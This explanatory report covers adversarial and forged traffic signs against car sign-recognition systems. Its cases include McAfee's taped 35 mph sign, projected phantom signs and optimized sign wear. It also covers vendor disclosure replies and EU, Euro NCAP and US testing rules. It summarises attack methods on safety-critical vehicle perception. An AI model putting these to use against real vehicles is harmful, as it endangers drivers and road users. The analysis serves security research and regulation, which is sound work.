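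In the talk, Tesla publicly described a memory based on distance, and gave signs as one reason for it, more than three years before Wang and colleagues presented their study. The talk does not show that the car keeps a sign icon on the screen until it has passed the sign. Karpathy's example was a car working out whether it is in a turning lane, and the memory he described holds features for the network, not a list of detected signs and their positions. Tesla was also describing FSD software that was still under development and that it has changed a great deal since.

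### Model type and frame rate

Karpathy also disclosed the type of network, which owner's manuals generally leave out. For object detection, Tesla used a one-stage detector similar to YOLO, built on a base network shared with other tasks, such as finding traffic lights and lane lines. An earlier version analyzed one image at a time. Later versions combined the images from eight cameras and then added the memory.

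This information could help a researcher choose a surrogate. A YOLO model would have been a reasonable choice for the earlier version, although the training images would still have differed. It would be a poorer match for the later versions, because a printed pattern would have to affect a network that combines several views and retains information from earlier ones.

Karpathy said that Tesla's cameras delivered about 36 images per second. At that rate, the 0.42 seconds that were enough to fool a Tesla in the phantom study are about 15 frames instead of the eight first estimated. The research system for roadworks could then also have accepted the sign, if it ran at the same rate. The Tesla may therefore have used more frames than first estimated before accepting the sign, although it may not have used every frame.

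### How McAfee found the link to cruise control

For McAfee, the most important design detail was whether a sign could change a Tesla's speed. The researchers had already made the car display 85 mph for an altered 35 mph sign. They could not find a plain statement of what else the car did with that number, so they pieced the answer together from several sources:

1. After an extensive search, they found a forum discussion in which owners said that Tesla's adaptive cruise control could take its speed from speed limit signs. Most participants thought so, but some were confused about whether the car could really do it.
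2. They then looked through Tesla's release notes. One note on cruise control told drivers that they could now immediately set their speed to the one determined by Speed Assist.
3. That led them to the description of Speed Assist, a feature that Tesla had introduced quietly in 2014. It supplied the missing link between the camera's reading and the cruise control.
4. They concluded that an altered sign might make the car speed up, and confirmed it on a colleague's Tesla.

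No single document described every step. The forum gave the researchers the idea but was unreliable, and the release note confirmed the connection without mentioning signs. They had to use the car itself to learn that the driver had to double-tap the lever.

Other manufacturers have been more direct. Ford's *what is speed sign recognition* describes the link between signs and cruise control. One Mercedes-Benz manual explains that when the display shows two speed limits, the car passes the one on the left to the speed limiter or the adaptive cruise control. A researcher who read that sentence would know which of the two readings to attack, but drivers need the information too, because they can hardly supervise a function if they don't know that a sign can change their speed.

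### Map data and the missing evidence

Wang and colleagues also searched public documents for evidence that cars combine camera images with other data. They found none for 12 of the 13 brands with TSR, including all the brands they tested. They write that these brands' official websites and manuals mention only the camera.

That count is hard to reconcile with other documents from the same brands. At least eight of the 13 have published something that mentions map, GPS or navigation data:

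- **Tesla** compared the signs it detected with GPS data, according to the early Model S manual.
- **BMW** takes stored navigation data into account and also shows limits on roads without signs, as BMW explains in a manual for the 2018 i3.
- **Nissan** bases the displayed limit on map data and live camera recognition, according to Nissan's European manual for the 2025 Qashqai.
- **Toyota** uses the camera, the navigation system or both, depending on the car's equipment.
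- **Mazda** displays the limit stored in the navigation system if the camera does not recognize a sign.
- **Kia** uses road signs and navigation data, or signs alone if navigation is unavailable, according to Kia's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist (ISLA)*.
- **Hyundai** tells owners in Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist (ISLA)* that the function may not work properly unless they update the navigation software regularly.
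- **Ford** notes on its British website that stored navigation data may influence the displayed limit.

Several of these documents are clearly older than the search by Wang and colleagues, though others may be newer and some apply outside the United States. BMW's first production system already compared the camera's readings with navigation data, according to Alan Harman's *New Speed-Reading System to Debut on BMW 7-Series* (2008). Kia described using navigation data in a 2024 manual for the American market. With the early Tesla manual, that makes three brands, but the count of 12 allows for only one.

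A stricter definition of combining data would explain part of the difference. Tesla's early system compared two sources, while Mazda's rule uses the map only when the camera finds nothing. But Wang and colleagues write that the documents do not mention other sources at all, which a stricter definition can't explain. They may have looked at other models or pages.

The finding would be weak evidence even if the count were right, because manuals are written to teach drivers how to use the function and when not to trust it. For example, Tesla's more recent page on Speed Assist no longer explains how the car combines signs with GPS data, but a list of possible errors further down includes incorrect or outdated limits in the map database. Someone who read only the description of how the feature works could easily miss that the car uses a map.

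Equipment also matters, since two cars of the same model can differ in whether they have navigation. According to the Nissan manual, the speed limit display may be unavailable if the map data license has expired. Someone testing a rental car might not know whether it has navigation or whether its license is current.

Cars also use less obvious inputs. BMW uses the rain sensor to check signs that apply only on wet roads. Honda's page describes a camera that reads the signs, but using the turn signal can also clear them from the display. These inputs can change what a tester sees, though they are unlikely to help the car detect a false sign.

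Vendors that mention map data seldom disclose how much weight it has. Opel tells drivers that the displayed sign may come from the camera or the map. Tesla is a little more specific about stop signs, warning in a Model Y manual that even the latest map does not include all of them, so the car relies heavily on its cameras and may ignore an intersection that they cannot see. This suggests that a hiding attack is more likely to work at an intersection missing from the map, but a tester would have to measure the difference.

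Technical documents can be more precise. In its product information for the G12, a version of the 7 Series, BMW explains that the car generally ignores speed limits for a highway exit if it drives past the exit, but only if the map is up to date. BMW also warns that the display can show signs from a parallel road as if they applied to the current road. A researcher could test both statements without access to the software.

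Under Mazda's rule, a map can supply a speed limit after the camera has missed the sign, which adds to the doubt about the speed limit results in the rooftop tests.

### Stickers and signs that only look real

Vendors warn in their manuals about errors that resemble the effects of adversarial signs. In a 2016 manual for the X5, BMW says that signs fully or partly covered by "objects, stickers or paint" can cause incorrect information. Hiding attacks usually use these same means, though BMW was probably thinking of vandalism and dirt.

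Warnings about false detections are just as common. Toyota warns about stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead and signs that resemble supported ones. The sticker warning describes an accidental version of an appearing attack from the back of a vehicle. Honda warns that signboards or structures with a similar color or shape may cause the car to display signs that don't exist.

These warnings confirm that the manufacturers know about such errors, but they don't show how often the errors occur or whether anyone tested patterns optimized to cause them. A manual would carry the same warning whether the system misreads one sticker in ten or one in a thousand. It also wouldn't include results that a company gives only to authorities.

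After McAfee's test, a Mobileye spokesperson said the company did not consider the tampering an adversarial attack because the altered signs could confuse a human eye, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. By that definition, a developer could leave McAfee's strip of tape out of its adversarial tests. The spokesperson added that regulators determine the fonts on traffic signs.

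### Patents, supplier papers and safety reports

Patents are a more promising place to look for the missing rules, because an applicant must explain how to carry out the invention. A patent on storing the positions of signs could describe exactly when a system saves and deletes a sign. It would also show that the idea was public by a certain date, but not that any car on sale uses the method, since companies patent many inventions they never build. A supplier may also own the patent on a function that a carmaker sells under its own name, which makes it harder to link the patent to a car.

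Research papers from suppliers have a similar limitation. The paper by Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the supplier Harman, describes an attack on an unnamed car, not the design of a Harman product. A supplier's paper about its own detector would be more useful for choosing a surrogate if the published version resembles the one in the car.

Safety reports and similar posts from robotaxi companies describe the system at a higher level. Waymo's posts about its maps and validation layer support the company's case that the whole vehicle is safe, but readers cannot work out from them how many frames the system needs before it accepts a sign.

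### Design facts by source

| Source | What it reveals | What a tester still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's manuals | Supported signs, some uses of map data, when a sign appears and disappears, and known causes of error | Time needed to store a sign, most distances and durations, type of network, and error rates |
| BMW's product information | Type of camera, and how the map affects signs at highway exits | Weight of the map compared with the camera |
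| Tesla's release notes | When the cameras began to read speed limits, on which roads and hardware, and a link between Speed Assist and cruise control | How the car resolves a conflict between a sign and the map |
| *Tesla AI day 2021* | Type of detector, frame rate, and a memory based on time and distance | Length of the memory, and whether the sign display uses it |
| Waymo's public posts | Signs in the maps, main types of model, and a separate check of planned paths | Weight of the map, and where the separate check gets its information about signs |
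| Supplier papers | Attack methods, as in the Harman paper, or the design of a research version | Whether a production car uses the same design |
| Patents | Possible rules for storing and deleting signs | Whether any car on sale uses them |

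## What happens when researchers report a weakness

Security researchers usually tell a vendor about a weakness privately before they publish it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This gives the vendor time to prepare a fix, and its reply may reveal more about the product than the manual does. McAfee, the Ben-Gurion group, and Wang and colleagues all contacted vendors about signs that fooled the vendors' products. None of the three research teams reported a fix for the product they had tested, and Mobileye disputed that its product needed one.

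### McAfee's report to Tesla and Mobileye

McAfee told Tesla on September 27, 2019, that altered 35 mph signs could make its cars read them as 85 mph, and told Mobileye on October 3. Its disclosure policy gave both companies at least 90 days before publication. McAfee published the findings on February 19, 2020, 145 days after telling Tesla and 139 days after telling Mobileye.

Both companies thanked McAfee and showed interest, but neither expressed any current plan to fix the existing hardware. According to MIT Technology Review, however, Tesla ruled out fixing the problem in that generation of hardware. Neither source quotes Tesla directly, so it is unclear which version is closer to its reply.

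Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of advanced threat research, said that owners could not upgrade the first version of Tesla's hardware to a newer one. That ruled out a new camera system, but a software change might still have helped. For example, cruise control could have required the driver to confirm any speed limit far above the previous one. Tesla might have been able to make that change alone, but improving the sign reader would have required work by Mobileye. According to Fortune, Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in new cars in 2016, so neither company had much commercial reason to improve the system in older cars.

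The companies also had reasons to give the problem low priority. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time" and did not consider the weakness a serious risk to motorists. The car accelerated only after the driver double-tapped a lever. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases, and McAfee's brief test of a 2020 vehicle supported this.

But other carmakers used these cameras too. McAfee said more than 40 million vehicles had a Mobileye camera, though many of them would have had other versions. A report to a supplier can in principle help every carmaker that buys the same part, but McAfee did not mention whether Mobileye warned any of its other customers.

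### Replies to the Ben-Gurion researchers

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues write in *Phantom of the ADAS* that they kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email from early May to October 2019. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) described the tests with projected signs in *MobilBye* in June, less than two months after the first email. This was a shorter gap between first contact and publication than McAfee's.

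Mobileye executives gave the company's fullest reply in a conference call with a reporter, described in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. They insisted that the researchers had found no exploit, vulnerability or flaw. In their view, the system had detected an image of a street sign and correctly accepted it.

Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* later presented a direct quotation from Mobileye, passed on by the researchers, that closely matches the Ars reporter's own summary of the call. The quotation is therefore good evidence of Mobileye's position but probably not of its exact words.

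The executives also told Ars Technica that this level of image recognition would be enough for a semi-autonomous car, which could limit the effects of a false sign by using data that conflicts with it, such as GPS. The reporter agreed that comparing several inputs is a good defense but objected that it may fail if several are weak. This objection applies especially to temporary speed limits, which a map may not contain.

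Tesla declined to comment on the early findings because the researchers had activated an experimental stop sign function in the car's software for one of their demonstrations. According to Threatpost, Tesla told them that it could not comment on a car's behavior after "manual modifications to the internal configuration". This was a reasonable objection to the stop sign test, because owners did not yet have that function. The researchers left the demonstration out of their paper.

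The objection applied to only some of the researchers' findings. They said that their changes had not affected the car's other reactions, such as braking for a projected pedestrian and following false lane lines. They also said that Tesla had since removed the experimental code. This would have made the stop sign test harder to repeat, but it does not show that Tesla made the function more resistant to false signs.

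By October 2020, the researchers were testing newer Tesla hardware with a stop sign flashed on a billboard. Tesla's answer to them was now that Autopilot was only for a fully attentive driver who was ready to take over, WIRED reported in *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. His claim is supported by a 2019 survey in which almost half of respondents thought they could safely let go of the wheel with Autopilot running, according to Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

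In its answer, Tesla discussed who should deal with an error and did not deny that the car had made one. The answer is more convincing when the car misses a real sign than when it brakes for a false one. An attentive driver can see a stop sign that the car has missed and brake in time. If the car brakes suddenly for a false sign, the driver can react only after the braking has begun, and the driver behind may have even less time.

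Ben Nassi, who led the research, told WIRED that one fix, making a car ignore every object its other sensors did not confirm, would probably cause some accidents. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, thought the problem was already solved in cars with lidar. The researchers proposed a remedy that needs only a camera. It uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth, then combines their outputs to classify the object as real or fake. They reported a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives in their own tests, which were not run inside a Tesla or a Mobileye product.

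### Does an attack have to fool only the machine?

Mobileye has compared its cameras with human drivers in two ways. In the 2019 call, the executives limited "spoofing" to inputs that a person would not be expected to recognize as an attack. In 2020, a spokesperson argued that McAfee's tape was not an attack because a person would also read the altered sign as 85.

The two conditions are compatible, because a sign meets both if people overlook the alteration, or think it harmless, and still read the sign correctly. Mobileye's definition matches what many researchers mean by adversarial examples. But it excludes some methods that have worked on real products, as a comparison of four kinds of sign shows.

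| Sign | Would people recognize the attack? | Would it mislead people too? | Does it meet both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph sign with a strip of tape | Many did not | Mobileye says yes | Disputed |
| Speed limit projected onto a building | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Speed limit projected for 100 milliseconds | Many would not | No, if they do not see it | Yes |
| Stop sign with stickers that look like graffiti | Probably not | No | Yes |

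McAfee reported that many people did not realize the taped sign had been altered, but did not say whether they read it as 35 or 85. Mobileye's spokesperson gave no measurement of this either. Researchers could settle the question by showing drivers the sign for a second or two and asking what number they saw.

If most people read the altered sign as 85, Mobileye would have a fair point. A camera cannot be expected to read a number that people cannot, and the obvious remedy would be for the road authority to replace the sign. But a driver might still respond differently from the car, having good reason to doubt an 85 mph limit on a suburban street. The Tesla that McAfee tested began to accelerate toward that speed.

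The projected signs are a harder case for Mobileye. The Ars Technica reporter objected that the camera had accepted a sign that no human driver would. By the reasoning Mobileye later applied to the tape, this should count against the camera, because the sign fools the machine and not the person. But Mobileye's earlier definition excludes such a sign because a person can see the trick.

Mobileye's defense doesn't cover the very short projections. Its device accepted a sign that appeared for only 100 milliseconds, which many people would not notice. Those people could hardly recognize the sign as an attack or be misled by it, so it counts as spoofing even under the company's own definition.

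Nassi and colleagues partly agreed with Mobileye, which concluded that there was no flaw. They write that phantoms are "definitely not bugs", because they do not result from badly written code and a programmer cannot remove them by adding one more condition. But they see much the same facts as a sign of a deeper flaw, which is that developers have not trained object detectors to distinguish real objects from fake ones.

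A better criterion for drivers would be whether the car shows or acts on a sign that an attentive person would reject. The 90 km/h projection on a 30 km/h street meets it even if nobody notices the projector. The tape meets it wherever a driver would find an 85 mph limit implausible.

### Five named cars and one decoy

Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars they had tested, including the three that resisted every attack. Under an agreement with the companies, they published a list of five models without saying which one they had not tested. They describe including one untested model as the minimum anonymization needed to protect the companies. Judging from the list alone, each model has a four in five chance of having been tested and a one in five chance of being C2, the car that missed altered stop signs.

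Little else is known about the manufacturers' responses. Wang and colleagues do not report when they contacted the companies, what the companies replied, or whether C2's manufacturer changed its software. The agreement shows that there was some contact, but not that any company accepted the results or planned a fix.

Leaving a car model unnamed can protect its owners while a weakness remains. If the researchers had named C2, anyone who wanted to harm the driver of a particular car would have known whether the published attacks were likely to work on it. Anonymity gives less protection against someone who wants to cause a crash and does not care who is in it, because cars of many brands pass a stop sign on a public road and the attacker does not need to know which are vulnerable.

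The agreement also protected the companies from conclusions the evidence could not support. Without it, headlines would probably have named the whole brand, although the researchers had tested only one of its models.

The published cases show little sign that anonymity makes manufacturers more willing to cooperate with researchers. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars and mention no technical information from the manufacturers. McAfee, which named the companies, also received polite replies and learned that newer Mobileye cameras handled altered signs better.

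The clearest drawback of anonymity is that the results are harder to check. McAfee named the cars, the hardware version and the chip, and published a list of its tests and conditions, so anyone with the same model could try to repeat them. To be sure of including the four cars from the 2025 comparison, another team would have to test all five candidate models, which is expensive but possible. There is no list of candidates for the two cars that Ma and colleagues fooled with false signs.

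Buyers choosing between the five models also cannot tell which one is C2, so they cannot avoid it or favor a car that resisted the attacks. The uncertainty is unfair to the other manufacturers, because three get no credit for a good result and the maker of the decoy falls under suspicion although nobody tested its car.

Reporters asked Tesla and Mobileye about the tape and the projections, and Mobileye had to defend its reasoning in public. Reporters cannot ask C2's manufacturer whether it has fixed the stop sign problem, because nobody can identify the company. But publicity did not lead to a fix for the old Teslas, so these cases do not show that naming a company is enough to make it act.

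A time limit would reduce the conflict between these interests. Researchers could withhold a name until the manufacturer released a fix or a fixed period ended, whichever came first. Wang and colleagues mention no end date for their agreement, and the identity of C2 is still not public nearly two years after they presented the study.

### What reporting and reward programs cover

Tesla pays outsiders who report security flaws through its bug bounty program on the Bugcrowd platform. Under an undated update to the program's rules, Tesla offers $50,000 to $100,000 to a researcher who can remotely run code on the Autopilot computer. It offers nothing for "confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment", such as by adding lines to a road. Stickers on a sign, false signs and projections all modify the environment, so the exclusion probably covers every kind of sign attack that researchers have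 tried on a Tesla.

Tesla labels these "CWE-XKCD-1958 attacks", apparently as a joke. CWE is a standard catalog of software weaknesses, and number 1958 of the web comic xkcd makes the point that fake lines on a road would also fool human drivers. That argument is close to Mobileye's about the tape, and neither covers a sign that people read correctly but the car does not.

Researchers can still report weaknesses that the rule excludes from payment. On its *Product Security* page, Tesla asks researchers to send vehicle problems to a dedicated email address. In what seems to be an older version of the program's rules, Tesla asks for a "reasonable time" to correct a problem before publication but sets no deadline. It also supports open publication of security research and asks only for advance notice.

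The same rules reduce some of the legal risks of accessing a car's software. Tesla promises researchers who have its prior approval and a registered vehicle that it will treat their access to the car's computers as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also promises not to bring a copyright claim against them for bypassing protection, as long as they do not access other code. A team using a short-term rental would probably not qualify, but it would not need this protection just to drive past a sign.

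On its *Report a Vulnerability* page, Mobileye gives an email address and asks for the affected product and version, a description of the problem and any known exploits. Its product security team then contacts the sender. Mobileye doesn't mention a reward on the page, nor does it exclude attacks on the camera's perception. On another page, the company encourages researchers to report potential vulnerabilities, but it may still decide that a misread sign is not one, as its executives did in response to the projected signs in 2019.

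Waymo takes part in the reward program of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The program covers Waymo's website and apps, according to Google, but Waymo excludes research on its vehicles and on the Waymo Driver, its self-driving technology. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for finding a flaw in the app that calls a robotaxi, but not for finding a sign that makes the robotaxi stop. Waymo also warns riders that it may take legal action if they tamper with a car or try to bypass its security controls, though the warning does not mention roadside signs.

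Like Mobileye, the supplier Aumovio accepts reports. Through its *Product vulnerability disclosure program*, it welcomes information from academics and other researchers about possible weaknesses in its automotive products. A researcher who has tested a complete car may not know which supplier to contact, since carmakers seldom name the camera's maker in the manual.

ASRG, an automotive security group, asks researchers to contact the manufacturer first but will coordinate the disclosure if the manufacturer does not respond. This policy took effect on November 18, 2026. ASRG also helps researchers who want to remain anonymous or need a CVE, an identifier in a public catalog of security flaws. A CVE entry normally names the affected product, so a researcher who has promised a carmaker anonymity could not easily request one.

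## What regulators and rating bodies test, and who sees the results

A carmaker that wants to sell in the European Union has to pass an official test of how its cars read speed limits, whereas Tesla and Mobileye could decline to treat a misread sign as a security flaw. Under a procedure called type approval, a national authority approves each new model before sale, and a designated testing organization, called the technical service, runs the tests. Euro NCAP, which awards new cars up to five stars for safety, runs its own, longer test. Neither test includes tampered or forged signs, and the public sees only part of the results.

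### Six signs and 400 kilometers

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), amended in 2023, sets the European rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car back. A catalogue lists the speed limit signs of each member state. The rules don't cover stop signs, so a car could pass with C2's weakness undetected.

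For the first sign test, the technical service chooses at least three different signs that show a speed limit as a number, including electronic ones. The car drives past each sign faster than the limit on it and must display the right limit within two seconds of passing. A second test uses at least three signs that change the limit without stating the new one, for example by crossing out the old number. The car has to get every sign right. For the rest of the catalogue, the manufacturer only has to submit documents showing that the car can read them.

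The road test covers 400 km, at least 15% of it in darkness and at least a quarter on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways. The technical service may stop after 300 km if the result has settled, and may accept the manufacturer's own data for some portions. The measure is:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

The distance driven under a limit that the system should know is d_total, and d_correct is the part of that distance over which the system has the right limit. The car needs a d_correct of at least 90% of d_total overall and at least 80% on each road type.

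A car can pass both tests and still make frequent errors. The regulation does not specify how many times to repeat the test for each sign. With one run per sign, a car that misread one sign in four would pass the first test about 42% of the time (0.75³), if its errors were independent. In the road test, a car could show the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km and still reach 90%. That is equivalent to missing 133 signs and showing the wrong limit for 300 meters after each one.

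### Why altered signs fall outside the rules

The regulation's requirements do not cover signs with significant damage, such as fading or vandalism, or signs partly covered by foliage, snow or dirt. The stickers used in a hiding attack would presumably count as vandalism, so a car that misses a sign altered this way would still comply.

The omission was deliberate. In the introduction to the regulation, the European Commission lists vandalized and manipulated signs among the possible causes of ISA errors. It concludes that the system is a "best-effort" aid and that the driver is always responsible for obeying the traffic rules. Tesla responded similarly about the flashed stop signs.

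False signs are a harder problem because the sign test favors cars that act on the signs they detect, even when their maps disagree. The car's map must not include the positions of the test signs, and on a public road the signs must differ from the ones normally there. These rules are meant to check that cars read temporary signs at roadworks, so a car that ignored every limit contradicting its map would fail. The Commission also writes in the introduction that real signs with a number should always take precedence over other information in the car. A car can follow that principle safely only if it can distinguish real signs from fake ones. It could still reject a sign with the wrong shape or an impossible number without failing the test.

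Manufacturers do not publish t, the time a car needs to store a speed limit sign, but the rules also put a rough upper limit on it. An approved car has to read a speed limit sign that is in clear view for as little as one second, so if it relies on its camera, t should be at most about one second in good conditions. That is the top of the range that Wang and colleagues assumed for SysHA and SysAA. The true value could be much lower, and the rule doesn't apply to stop signs or to cars built for the American market.

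### Euro NCAP's 2,000 km test

Until 2025, Euro NCAP checked speed limit displays on a route of only 100 km, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026). A test laboratory now drives each car at least 2,000 km through three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance at night. It calculates two scores:

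distance accuracy = D_correct / D_total

event accuracy = E_correct / E_total

The first resembles the European measure. The second is event accuracy, where an event is mainly a change in the legal limit or in the limit the car displays. The display has to change within two seconds of the legal limit changing. If a car picks up a false limit from a sign on a parallel road, that counts as an event the car got wrong, even if the display recovers 100 meters later. Event accuracy is therefore much better than the first measure at revealing the kind of error an appearing attack would cause.

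| | EU type approval | Euro NCAP since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Road test | 400 km, or over 300 km if the result has settled | At least 2,000 km in three to five countries |
| Distance with the right limit | At least 90%, and 80% on each road type | More than 80% |
| Changes handled correctly | No threshold in the road test | More than 80%, less an allowance of 10% |
| Signs placed for the test | At least three with a number and three without | None |
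| Tampered or forged signs | Not tested | Not tested |
| Worn signs | Outside the requirements if significantly damaged | No separate test |

Euro NCAP's route uses public roads, so it will presumably pass some worn signs. But the protocol does not require separate results for them. A car that missed every faded sign and no others could therefore get the same score as a car whose errors had other causes.

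Accuracy is worth four of the 20 points for speed assistance. Cruise control that takes its speed from the recognized limit can earn eight points, and the manufacturer may choose whether the driver has to confirm the new speed. A manufacturer could leave out a safeguard like the double tap required in the Tesla McAfee tested and still get full points.

Euro NCAP has good reason to reward this link. Speed was a factor in 59% of road deaths in 2024, according to the charity Brake, cited in What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, while nobody has documented a death from an adversarial sign. But the reward also encourages manufacturers to let signs control speed, and no test checks how the speed control responds to a false sign.

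The public gets the rating and some remarks on the design. For example, Euro NCAP states on its website that the MG ZS Hybrid combines map data with camera images to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. In one set of ratings for highway assisted driving, it reported that the BYD Atto 3 did not interpret road signs correctly. Manufacturers must also give Euro NCAP a dossier of background information on the speed limit function, but the protocol does not provide for its publication.

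### Error rates on ordinary roads

Thatcham Research ran the largest recent independent test, which included the MG ZS. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the testers drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles in more than three weeks.

| Car | Distance with the right limit | Changes of limit handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
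| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three distance figures would meet the European threshold. The MG would probably pass Euro NCAP's event test too, since the 10% allowance lowers the pass mark to 70% or 72%, depending on how it is applied. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, suggested a minimum of 90% of events, which only the BMW would have reached. The published accounts do not give the number of limit changes, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

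The size of the errors also matters. The Tesla was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three cars displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5 and 100 mph. Ma and colleagues deliberately caused a similar error with a false 5 km/h sign. Checking readings against a list of each country's legal limits would be a simple way to remove many impossible ones, but it would not stop a false sign with a plausible number.

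Euro NCAP's own method produced similar figures in a demonstration with five cars. What Car? reports that a Volvo EX90 showed the right speed limit for 80% of the drive and identified 76% of the changes in the limit. A Kia EV3 had the best overall score, at 92%. The route was only 35 miles long, and Euro NCAP warned that the data did not represent the cars' real performance.

These error rates are a baseline for anyone who tests altered signs, but they describe the whole system, including errors caused by outdated maps and by signs that apply only to other lanes. The Tesla, for instance, had trouble with LED signs and with poor map data in the countryside. The MG's 26% error rate therefore doesn't mean that its camera misreads 26% of clean signs.

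### Worn signs

Recent studies of worn and obscured signs have mostly tested academic models. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged signs. The generator represents rust, cracks, dirt and peeling paint as a list of numbers, called a style code. A search program then looks for the kind of damage that most confuses a classifier:

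minimize over s: p(y | G(x, s))

- x is the clean sign, and s is the style code for the damage.
- G(x, s) is the picture of the sign with that damage.
- p(y | G(x, s)) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label y.

The researchers tested eight model architectures on two sign datasets. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in September 2026 that the attack succeeded almost every time against small networks such as ResNet-18. The 32 people surveyed found the images nearly as natural as photographs of real damage. The attack also worked when the researchers printed speed limit signs and photographed them indoors and outdoors.

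This shows that natural-looking damage can fool a classifier, but not that naturally worn signs often do. The program searched for the worst damage it could find, and real weathering isn't selected that way. The tests also used only classifiers, and as with the early version of RP2, an attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector or a complete car.

The results are still useful to manufacturers, because training on the generated images made models better at reading signs with real damage. But an investigator would find it hard to prove such an attack, because a sign altered this way looks like one that needs replacing.

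*Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* tested signs partly hidden by ordinary obstructions, without searching for the obstructions that would cause the most errors. A network trained only on fully visible signs read 95% of visible signs and 64% of partly hidden ones. Two larger networks read 56.25% and 52.08% of the hidden signs. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of only 48 images, so the differences between the networks may be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 96% when the training data included real photographs of hidden signs. Artificially obscured images helped much less.

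Distance is a related problem. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested models on sign images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. ResNet50, a standard network, classified 87.7% correctly, and CLIP, the best model, classified 93.1% correctly. These signs were small or far away but not necessarily worn, so the results don't show how well the models recognize signs with faded paint.

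Real examples of damaged signs are scarce. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes a system that helps road authorities find signs in poor condition. Its training set has 706 images of damaged signs, but 300 of them are ordinary signs with artificial damage, and the researchers collected only 89 themselves. The system grades damage by type and severity, from slight fading to extreme deformation. A test laboratory could use a similar scale to find the point at which a production car stops recognizing a sign, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

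### What manufacturers show to approval authorities

Cars also need approval for cybersecurity in the EU and in other countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155. The regulation relies mainly on the manufacturer's own analysis. An authority must certify the manufacturer's process for managing cyber risks and renew the certificate at least every three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, choose countermeasures, and test whether they work. The authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on the attacks it has detected.

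The regulation leaves open whether this analysis should cover altered road signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not touch any component of the car. But an annex lists manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. The annex does not name adversarial signs. A careful manufacturer would probably include them, but outsiders can't find out which manufacturers have done so.

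Two other UN regulations cover functions that can act on signs. Regulation No. 171 applies to driver assistance that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, and No. 157 applies to automated lane keeping, during which the driver may stop supervising. Under both, the manufacturer has to explain how the system works, analyze what could go wrong, and submit its safety work to an audit, and the technical service tests the vehicle. A draft for a broader UN regulation on automated driving would add a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. These requirements could lead a manufacturer to study misread signs as a hazard, whether the cause is an attacker or dirt, but they do not prescribe a set of adversarial signs.

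The approval file may contain much of the information that researchers lack, but neither Regulation No. 155 nor the European speed assistance rules give independent researchers a right to see it. Under Regulation No. 155, the authority keeps a formal set of documents and must treat trade secrets as confidential. The manufacturer may keep more sensitive material itself and show it only during an inspection. Similarly, under the speed assistance rules, the manufacturer describes the basic design, the sensors and the map sources to the technical service, and outlines in confidence how the system is protected against unauthorized changes.

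Even the authorities may not have the data most relevant to adversarial testing. A description of the "basic design" need not include the time required to store a sign or the rule for deleting it. Manufacturers must also report how drivers use ISA, including how often they switch it off or override it, but these reports do not cover how often it misreads a sign. The version of the map data in a car must be easy to check, so outside testers can record it and compare it when they repeat a test.

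### The United States

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards includes a test of traffic sign recognition.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mentions altered signs more plainly than the UN rules do. Its 2022 cybersecurity best practices advise manufacturers to consider attempts to manipulate what sensors detect, and list modified road signs alongside false GPS signals and blinded cameras. The advice is voluntary, and manufacturers do not have to publish any analysis.

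NHTSA's main steps in 2025 were to revise its order on reporting crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving, and to announce plans to adapt safety standards to vehicles without manual controls. Neither step concerned sign recognition testing. Crash reports can reveal a misread sign, but only after an accident and only if someone identifies the cause.

The agency has more power over defects. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, and recall notices are public. Waymo's November recall shows that errors interpreting temporary arrangements can lead to a recall. It is less clear whether a car that reads ordinary signs well but misses a deliberately altered one is legally defective.

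### Proposals for a standard test

Thatcham wants regulators to add event accuracy to type approval, which would make ordinary errors more visible but would not cover altered signs. A 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre went further and recommended systematic security testing of the AI models in automated cars.

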